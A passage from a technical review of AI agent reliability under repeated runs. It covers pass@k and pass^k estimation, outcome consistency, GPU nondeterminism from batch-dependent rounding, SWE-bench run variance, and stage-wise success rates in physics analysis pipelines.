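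They also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for a stable estimate of the correlation, and at least 32 on hard questions, because their estimates kept falling as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. The estimator probably causes much of this fall. It uses the variance of the observed question averages, which includes run-to-run noise of *σ*w²/*m*. This noise is large with two runs and negligible with 64, which would produce a fall of about this size. Evaluators who subtract the noise, a standard correction, may need fewer runs than recommended.

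### Succeeding at least once, and succeeding every time

A physicist who can easily recognize a correct result needs only one success among several runs. An observatory that processes new data every night without supervision needs every run to succeed. For a task with success rate *p* and independent runs, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the probability that all of them succeed is

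pass^k = pᵏ.

For a single run, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As *k* grows, pass@k rises toward 1 and pass^k falls toward 0, unless the agent always fails or always succeeds. Programmers have long reported pass@k for code-writing models, while pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. Pan and colleagues include measures like pass^k, which they call "all-of-k reporting", in their program for AI reliability because an average measures only capability.

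To estimate both from *n* runs with *c* successes, consider every possible group of *k* runs and count the groups that qualify. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, the estimates are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. If seven of the runs succeed, 35 of these groups contain only successes and one contains only failures. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 35/120, or 0.29, and the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. The agent looks almost perfect if its developers report pass@3 and rather poor if they report pass^3.

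The plug-in estimate, which cubes the observed rate to give 0.7³ = 0.34, is too high on average. If the true rate is 0.7, the true pass^3 is 0.343, but the plug-in estimate from ten runs averages 0.386. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the plug-in estimate is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so the same successful run can appear two or three times in a group. The counting estimate uses only groups of distinct runs and is unbiased, meaning that its average is exactly *pᵏ*.

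The unbiased estimate is zero whenever there are fewer than *k* successes. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, reports the plug-in estimate. That is reasonable for a single task, where zero is too pessimistic for an agent that sometimes succeeds, but less so for an average over 507 tasks. The unbiased estimate's zeros on some tasks balance its overestimates on others, whereas the plug-in estimate's bias has the same sign on every task and does not average out.

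Unbiased estimates can also be very noisy when *k* is close to *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, which gives an estimate of 2.2 percent for pass^8. The paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but that chance is 17 percent if the true success rate is 0.8. With 7, 8, 9 or 10 successes, the estimate would be 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 percent, so a single run can change it by as much as 80 percentage points. Evaluators should keep *k* well below the number of runs.

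Even pass^3 is very uncertain after ten runs. Cubing the ends of the Wilson interval for 7 out of 10 gives a range from 0.06 to 0.71.

All of these formulas require that runs not influence one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) specifies "reset trials", in which earlier attempts leave nothing behind that could affect later ones. A run that finds the previous run's half-finished arrays on disk breaks this condition, because those arrays may affect whether it succeeds.

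### The same average, with different reliability

With several tasks, pass^k is the average of the pass^k values for each task. Raising the overall success rate to the power *k* gives the wrong answer if success rates differ between tasks. For example, one agent might always solve half of its tasks and never solve the other half, while another solves every task half the time. Both have an average success rate of 0.5. The first agent's pass^3 is 0.5, because it solves half the tasks three times out of three. The second agent's is 0.5³ = 0.125. Pass@3 reverses their order, with 0.5 for the first agent and 0.875 for the second.

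Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of difference with outcome consistency, which is the average over all *T* tasks of

(2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where *p̂ₜ* is the observed success rate on task *t*. The score for a task is 1 if all of its runs have the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed. Since (2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), outcome consistency is simply the within-task variance turned upside down and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table below gives the true values of the different measures for four imaginary agents.

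| Agent | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 | Outcome consistency | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Solves every task half the time | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves every task 95% of the time | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Never solves any task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Undefined |

An agent that never succeeds gets a perfect consistency score, (0 − 1)² = 1, so this score has to be interpreted together with the success rate.

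Outcome consistency is also overestimated when each task is run only a few times. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. A fair coin has a true consistency of 0, but five tosses can't split evenly, so the measured score is always above 0. Of the 32 possible sequences, 20 split 3 to 2 and score 0.04, 10 split 4 to 1 and score 0.36, and 2 are all the same and score 1. The average is 0.2. In general, a fair coin's average score over *K* tosses is 1/*K*. If the measured average is *C*, then (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1) removes the bias, which corrects the coin's 0.2 to 0.

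Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. But smaller models also fail more tasks on every run, and the measure counts each of those tasks as perfectly consistent. Comparing the models only on tasks that every model solves at least once would help separate the two explanations. An earlier preprint stated the measure incorrectly, so the published version is the one to use.

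The intraclass correlation is an even less direct measure of reliability. The agent that solves every task 95 percent of the time has a correlation of 0, because its tasks do not differ in difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless classify values below 0.5 as "poor reliability", though they note that a lack of variation among the tasks can also produce low values. They conclude that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent than GPT-4o, because on the hardest GAIA questions GPT-5 answered 44.2 percent correctly with a correlation of 0.63, while GPT-4o answered 6.6 percent correctly with a correlation of 0.30.

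However, their own figures imply that GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o. The published between-task variances and correlations imply a within-task variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so outcome consistency fell from about 0.83 to about 0.62. GPT-4o was consistent because it almost always failed, and GPT-5 had a higher correlation because it did well on some questions and poorly on others. GPT-5 was clearly the better agent, but its outcome was more likely to change when a user repeated a question.

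### One hundred repeats of data-science questions

Few studies repeat the same analysis often enough to measure the success rate on each task precisely. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) does this with DS-QA, a set of 100 questions from undergraduate statistics courses at the University of Edinburgh. The questions cover tasks such as cleaning data, drawing plots and fitting regressions. The paper reports results for 41 of them, each repeated 100 times under identical settings.

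An answer earns up to three points: one for finishing, one for matching the reference answer, and one for code that runs and solves the problem. A question's instability is the standard deviation of this score over the 100 repeats. For GPT-4o, instability rose with difficulty in almost every category. In data preparation, it was 0 on easy questions, 0.66 on medium ones and 0.81 on hard ones. The highest values were 0.99 for medium plotting questions and 1.00 for hard questions on supervised learning (fitting models that predict a known outcome). Ni and colleagues interpret these values to mean that a single run is "close to a coin toss".

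That interpretation depends on the scale. Ni and colleagues define instability as an ordinary standard deviation, but also describe a normalized version that runs from 0 to 1. If the values are normalized, 1.00 means an even split between full marks and none. On the original three-point scale, where the maximum standard deviation is 1.5, 1.00 could come from a model that earns full marks 87 percent of the time and zero otherwise.

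The scores for parts of an answer are easier to interpret. In 100 repeats of a question that required a linear regression of professors' evaluation scores on ratings of their appearance, 99 answers interpreted the coefficient correctly, but 51 left out the *p*-value, a standard measure of statistical significance. For a question on principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few, 99 percent of the answers identified the need to rescale the data, but only 16 percent justified the number of components. In a plotting question, all 100 histograms cut off part of the data and so failed the check on the axes. A single run would have revealed the histogram error, but would have had only about an even chance of revealing the missing *p*-value.

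With 100 repeats, the 95 percent confidence interval for a single question extends at most about 10 points either side of the measured success rate. Category averages are much less certain, because 41 questions spread over six topics and three difficulty levels leave only two or three for each combination. An average such as 0.99 for plotting may reflect one or two particular questions more than plotting in general.

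The models are also old. Ni and colleagues ran the tests between March and June 2025 on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. They do not claim that the results apply to newer models, but offer the protocol as a way to test whether they do.

### Simple questions for the newest models

Newer models still lose accuracy when they have to be right every time, even on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that have different names, numbers or layouts but the same difficulty. Every model answered every question six times, each time in a single turn and without tools.

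For the strictest measure, a model has to get all 16 answers right, four for each of the four variants. Kelly and colleagues estimate pass^4 for each variant and multiply the four results. The first five models in the table did best on this measure.

| Model | One try | Same question, four out of four | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
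| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models answer 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on one try, but average only 86 percent when all 16 answers have to be right. Repetition alone accounts for little of this drop, since requiring four correct answers to the same question lowers the average only from 96.9 to 95.5 percent. Most of the remaining drop comes from having to solve all four variants. The 86 percent therefore reflects both run-to-run variability and robustness to small changes in the question.

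If every answer had the same independent 96.9 percent chance of being right, only about 60 percent of families would have 16 correct answers. The actual figure is much higher because the errors are concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall from 100 percent comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions that it got right in only some runs. The errors cluster mostly on single questions rather than whole families. Within a family, the intraclass correlation was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models, so a model that failed one variant usually solved the others.

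The top models solve all 136 families when only one of the 16 answers has to be correct. Kelly and colleagues report a Wilson interval of 97.3 to 100 percent for this result, because the bootstrap they use elsewhere would have produced a zero-width interval.

Extra reasoning before the answer mainly improved consistency. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of families with 16 correct answers rose from 63.1 percent at low reasoning effort to 80.5 percent at high effort, but the share barely changed on questions about images. Misread images caused 73 percent of all wrong answers. Such errors are a concern for scientific agents that check their own plots, and the exam includes questions about simple charts.

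The exam concentrates on known weaknesses, so these percentages do not describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had gotten it wrong in four tries. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the selection did not target them directly. On the 136 original questions, a single person working without tools was right 91 percent of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody has asked people to answer all four variants four times each, so no human figure is comparable to the 86 percent.

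## Why identical runs diverge

Two runs with the same model, prompt and data do not perform exactly the same calculation. The model picks tokens partly at random, rounding errors on a shared server depend on what other users are doing, and tools can return different results the second time. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness in picking tokens.

### Random sampling

At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If token *i* has logit *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

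pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, and all others have much lower logits. The first token's probability is 73 percent at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and over 99.99 percent at 0.1. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

At temperatures above zero, a fixed random seed can make the random draws repeatable. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, can derive each request's randomness from its own seed, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. But the same draw is guaranteed to pick the same token only if the token probabilities are also the same, and they often differ between runs.

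### Rounding errors on a shared server

Computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers together make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. But if the small numbers are added to 1 separately, each is too small to change it, and the total stays at 1.

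This is enough to change which of two tokens the model outputs. Suppose token A's logit is the sum in that example, and token B's logit has nearly the same terms in a different order.

| Token | Terms | Exact total | Adding from the left | Adding from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0016, 0.0027, 1 | 1.0043 | 1.0078 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0.0016, 0.0026 | 1.0042 | 1 | 1.0078 |

Greedy decoding picks A if the computer adds from the left and B if it adds from the right. Real logits come from far longer sums, and the hardware often keeps more digits in intermediate results, so the choice usually changes only when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits. Yuan and colleagues give a real example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, "have" led with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The first pair corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125,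 and the second to almost none. Since BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, a single rounding step could explain the change.

The order of addition changes because servers process requests in batches, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, two parts of the GPU share the row and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If other requests keep the GPU busy, one part adds the whole row from left to right.

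In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified variation in batch size, which depends on how many other requests a server is handling, as the main cause of nondeterminism. Its post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rejects the common explanation that parallel calculations finish in a random order, because the same matrix multiplication, run twice, normally gives exactly the same bits. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the post's conclusion that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies", which also affects servers without GPUs.

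### How one token redirects a run

Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input, so it changes the probabilities of all later tokens. In an agent, a different token can also change a tool call, and the tool's output then changes the input further.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. The agent had to change how a component of Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, found the right place for the code, and passed the tests.

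This doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, because many later tokens also differed. Testing that would require restarting many runs from each version of the sentence and comparing their success rates.

Long outputs give small errors more chances to matter. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, 5 percent of 500-token answers would contain a flip, compared with 63 percent of 10,000-token answers. This problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps.

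Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For two models without long reasoning, the standard deviation was less than 2 points for accuracy and about 100 to 200 tokens for answer length. The hardware differed between these runs, so they weren't fully identical, but people who use a model over the internet usually can't see or control the hardware.

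Higher precision greatly reduces divergence. On another set of mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with only 2.2 percent in FP32, a 32-bit format. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

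### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab made the computation batch-invariant by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. All the completions in its test were then identical, but a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS built the method into SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to 34 percent. In each set of 50 trials with the same prompt, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and its deterministic mode produced only one.

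The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent in throughput, the amount of text a server generates per second. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56 percent loss when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids most of this loss by filling the batch with dummy requests so that its size never changes during generation. One step with 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, 88.4 with batch-invariant computation and 19.4 in normal operation.

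Besides batch size, runs can differ in whether the server splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, by comparing every bit of the logits. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched perfectly. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test, including the test of batch size. A mismatch in the last digits doesn't necessarily change a token, but it means that the mode can't guarantee identical text. Their own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and comes with a formal proof, but it is still slower than the normal modes.

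Batch invariance does not carry over to other hardware either. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition for the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. Those layers then produced identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPUs.

Batch-invariant computation can remove this source of variation if the implementation supports the model and the hardware stays the same. It makes an agent repeatable but no more accurate. A deterministic agent will repeat its mistakes when given the same prompt, and a trivial change to the prompt may lead to a different result. An evaluator would therefore still need runs with different seeds or wordings to find out how much an analysis depends on chance.

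### Hidden settings and changing surroundings

Users often can't set the temperature of reasoning models. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero for the models that allowed this, so that any remaining variation came from other sources, but they had to keep the providers' defaults for reasoning models. Differences in consistency between the two groups may therefore partly reflect different settings.

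An available setting can also have little effect. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and got the same sequence of actions in more than 99 percent of runs. This overstated the agent's consistency, because the service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens, below 1. After Mehta lowered top-p, the agent followed about three different sequences per question.

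A run's environment can change even when the model doesn't. Web searches return new pages, files may appear in a different order, and a physics simulation draws new random numbers unless someone fixes its seed. Time limits add variation because a program may finish in time on an idle machine but not on a busy one.

Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight had different prompts. This raised the apparent disagreement between GPUs by as much as 37.6 percentage points on prompts that would otherwise have matched. They held the date constant in all the experiments they report. Such mistakes are easy to overlook, but evaluators can catch them by saving the exact text that the model receives.

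### 60,000 attempts at software repair

The Django runs come from the largest of these experiments on agents. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for agents to fix, with automated tests to check the fixes. The results show how agents' runs diverge, but they can't supply a success rate for a physics pipeline because the benchmark tests software repair, not scientific analysis.

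The experiment combined three models with two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. Each combination ran ten times per task at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at zero. This produced 60,000 trajectories, which are complete records of a run's prompts, model output and tool results. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten passes through the benchmark.

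| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

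The best and worst of the ten passes were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could therefore see an improvement of a few points by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 passes per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. The standard deviation is a better measure to report than the gap between best and worst, because that gap tends to grow with the number of passes.

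Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread for any of the six combinations. The spread rose for four of them, though ten passes are too few to establish an increase for any one. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. Temperature zero is therefore a poor general remedy, at least for agents that take many steps.

With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero (greedy decoding). Both are within about the first 1 percent of the trajectory, so greedy decoding delayed the divergence but left nearly the whole run for differences to build up.

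Agents solved far more tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) than in all five (pass^5). DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1), but its pass@5 was 52.9 percent and its pass^5 only 15.5 percent. Devstral-2 on nano-agent performed better, with 63.5, 76.2 and 49.1 percent respectively. Bjarnason and colleagues state in their introduction that the largest gap between best and worst case is 24.9 points, but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

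Both scaffolds kept the full history of each run in the model's context. Many commercial agents instead summarize older material to save space. This might add another source of variation, which Bjarnason and colleagues didn't test.

### Measuring how much two paths differ

Rabanser and colleagues define two measures of trajectory consistency. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each action type in two runs, and *m* is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

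JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

The divergence between two runs is 0 if each action type makes up the same share of both, and 1 if they have no action types in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs.

The second measure compares the order of actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and again subtracts the average from 1. Suppose one run inspects the files, converts them, selects events and makes a plot, while another selects events before converting the files. Their consistency by frequency is 1, because both runs take the same actions. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions, and each sequence has four actions, so their consistency by order is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

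Rabanser and colleagues found much higher consistency by frequency than by order, a pattern they call "what but not when". The definitions guarantee part of this result, because any difference in frequencies also requires edits to the sequence, while reordering alone leaves the frequencies unchanged. The frequency score can therefore never be lower than the order score, and only the size of the gap provides information about the agents.

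Both scores also leave out what the agent passes to its tools. That matters in science, where most actions may be "run a Python script" and the differences are inside the scripts. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the consistency of actions and of their inputs separately. Six models performed 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each, or 1,140 runs in all. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences had to start with the model and the servers running it. The temperature was 1, so the experiment can't separate the effects of deliberate sampling from those of rounding errors.

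The order of the tools was fairly stable, with an average consistency of 0.87. The arguments were less consistent, with two runs sharing 69 percent of argument values on average. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered this share to 52 percent. Sixty percent of divergences occurred within the first two steps, but even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so these steps made up most of a run.

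Yagubyan found that task-and-model combinations with more consistent tool sequences were correct 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the others, while the consistency of the arguments passed to those tools made no clear difference. The scoring rules explain part of the first result, because they require certain tools and count a run as wrong if it skips one. The second result may not hold for scientific analyses. Two wordings of an email search can work equally well, but raising a photon threshold from 25 to 35 GeV selects different events.

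Different paths aren't necessarily a weakness if the final results agree. Two analyses that estimate the background in different ways and reach the same answer are better evidence than the same script run twice, because they are less likely to share a mistake. But the results themselves have to agree, since two runs that both pass a loose tolerance may still contain different errors. Varying paths also make costs harder to predict.

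### Whether inconsistency is a sign of error

Mehta tested whether inconsistent behavior predicts wrong answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or give an answer. Three models each attempted 100 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, making 3,000 runs in total. They followed an average of 2.0 to 4.2 different action sequences per question. Accuracy was much lower on the questions with many sequences.

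| Model | Accuracy with at most 2 sequences | Accuracy with at least 6 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% (79 questions) | 43.3% (9 questions) |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% (70 questions) | 25.0% (10 questions) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.0% (25 questions) | 60.0% (29 questions) |

The study's best-known figure is that 69 percent of divergence began at the second step, the first search query. This figure comes from Llama alone, whose runs first split at that step on 59 questions. In a later version of the study, with 200 questions and newer models, Llama's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, but those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did so on only 4 to 6 percent. The early split is therefore mostly a trait of one older model. Agreement at the second step also predicted errors no better, or only slightly better, than chance.

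The later version found that Llama's accuracy on the same 20 questions was 82 percent at both temperature zero and 0.7. The first version had reported that temperature zero raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but it compared 20 questions at temperature zero with all 100 at 0.7. Unlike the software agents, Claude and Gemini followed the same sequence of actions every time they answered a given question at temperature zero, perhaps because these runs lasted only a few steps.

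Harder questions could cause both inconsistency and errors, without one leading to the other. In a later version, Mehta checks this by grouping questions by their average accuracy across all models. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was still −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only about −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and practically zero for Claude. Inconsistency is thus a useful warning for some models, but much of the original gap reflects question difficulty.

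Consistency is an even less reliable sign of correctness. In 61 cases on the hardest questions, a model followed no more than two sequences, and in 52 of those cases most of its answers were marked wrong. In about 30 percent of those 52, the scoring rule had rejected correct answers, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". In the rest, the model repeated the same mistake.

Disagreement between runs' final answers is stronger evidence of error than disagreement between the steps taken to reach them. If a question has only one right answer and ten runs split six to four between two answers, at least four runs must be wrong. This reasoning fails when several answers are defensible, as they often are in data analysis.

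## Where pipelines fail, and why

When final answers disagree, evaluators can tell that something went wrong, but not where. To find a pipeline's weak point, they have to score its stages as well as its result. An agent's success rate on a stage can depend on whether it starts from someone else's correct files or from its own earlier work.

### Stage rates and end-to-end rates

An evaluator can test a stage alone by giving every run correct inputs from the reference solution. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the agent work through the whole pipeline and calculate the conditional stage success rate, which is the share of runs that pass a stage among those that passed all the earlier ones. The end-to-end success rate is the share of all runs that pass every stage.

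Suppose that 100 runs start a pipeline, 80 pass the first stage, 60 of those pass the second, and 45 of those pass the third. The conditional rates are 80, 75 and 75 percent, and their product is the end-to-end rate:

80/100 × 60/80 × 45/60 = 45/100.

If each stage's pass rate is calculated only over runs that passed every earlier stage, multiplying these conditional rates always gives the end-to-end pass rate, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Multiplying the pass rates of stages tested alone works only if they equal the conditional rates. For that, the agent's own accepted output has to serve the next stage as well as the reference files would, and passing one stage must not make passing the next any more or less likely.

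A loose check can break the first condition, because a file that is right to within 5 percent may still cause problems in later stages. The condition can also break because an agent in the middle of a pipeline may carry a long history of earlier stages in its context, which an agent tested on one stage doesn't have. The number of prompts can matter too. In one experiment, Gemini Flash 3 completed every run with one prompt and none with five.

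The second condition fails when tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might pass each of three stages 90 percent of the time on easy tasks and 30 percent on hard ones, with tasks split evenly between the two.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| All tasks, each stage tested alone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 37.8% |
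| All tasks, conditional rates | 60% | 75% | 84% | 37.8% |

Multiplying the three rates of 60 percent gives 21.6 percent, far below the true 37.8 percent. The conditional rates rise from stage to stage even though the stages are equally hard, because most of the hard tasks have dropped out by the end.

A shared cause has the same effect on a single task. If the agent misunderstands the file format in some runs and those runs fail at every stage, the failures overlap and the product is too low. The product can also be too high, for example when an agent passes a difficult first stage but uses most of its time limit on it, leaving less time for the rest.

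If the stage success rates still hold inside the pipeline but the overlap between failures is unknown, the end-to-end success rate can't be higher than the lowest stage success rate or lower than 100 percent minus the sum of the stage failure rates.

### The Higgs pipeline

Gendreau-Distler and colleagues ran their largest test in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested each of three stages 219 times and allowed up to five corrections per run.

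| Stage | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 126 of 219 | 58 ± 3% |
| Separating signal from background | 194 of 219 | 88 ± 2% |
| Setting category boundaries | 162 of 219 | 74 ± 3% |

If the stages were independent, about 38 percent of complete runs would succeed (0.575 × 0.886 × 0.740), with a standard error of about 3 points. Without that assumption, the same stage rates are compatible with any overall success rate from 20 to 58 percent.

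The paper gives an "overall completion rate" of about 57 percent, which matches the rate for the data-preparation stage (126 of 219, or 57.5 percent) and appears in the discussion of that stage. The experiment did not measure an end-to-end rate, because each stage started from correct inputs and the runs of different stages weren't parts of the same attempt.

Independence between stages is a reasonable guess. There is only one task, every stage starts with new instructions to the model, and a stage passes only if its output matches the reference exactly, so after a pass the next stage receives the same numbers as in its own test. The 38 percent estimate is still a prediction, and checking it would take perhaps a hundred uninterrupted runs.

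The paper's comparison of 20 models has a similar problem. Nine of them succeeded at least once at every stage, and Gendreau-Distler and colleagues describe these nine as having completed the entire pipeline. Each model had about ten runs per stage. A model that passes each of five independent stages 10 percent of the time has a fair chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs at any given stage, but it would complete the whole pipeline only once in 100,000 runs on average.

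### Reach

An end-to-end rate ignores partial progress, so a run that crashes on the first file counts the same as one that gets everything right except the final plot. *HEPTAPOD* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) measures partial progress with reach, the weighted share of the pipeline that a run completes before its first failure. The task is to simulate leptoquarks (hypothetical particles that decay to a lepton and a quark) at three masses and recover those masses from the decay products.

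| Stage | Weight | The run passes if it has produced | Reach if this is the last stage passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | 0.10 | A valid description of the particle for the simulation programs | 0.10 |
| Collisions | 0.15 | At least 100 simulated collisions | 0.25 |
| Showering | 0.10 | At least 100 records of the resulting particles | 0.35 |
| Jet clustering | 0.10 | At least 100 records of particles grouped into jets | 0.45 |
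| Reconstruction | 0.05 | At least 50 reconstructed masses | 0.50 |
| Correct mass | 0.50 | Peaks within 10 percent of all three masses, and a plot | 1.00 |

Let *S*ᵢ be 1 if a run passes stage *i* and 0 if it fails, and let *w*ᵢ be the stage's weight. With weights that add up to 1, the reach is

R = Σᵢ wᵢ (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sᵢ).

A run that fails only the last stage gets 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.50.

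The product in the paper's printed formula instead stops at the stage before *i*, so a stage earns its weight whenever the earlier stages passed, even if it failed itself. A run that failed only the last stage would get 1.00, and one that failed immediately would get 0.10. This must be a misprint, because the accompanying text requires a stage "and every prior stage" to have passed, and the published curves level off near 0.5 for runs that fail only at the end. HEPTAPOD's tools completed seven runs and failed only the last stage in three, which gives a mean reach of 0.85, but anyone who copied the printed formula would get 1.00.

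The mean reach also follows from the conditional rates. If *q*ᵢ is the conditional rate of stage *i*, it is

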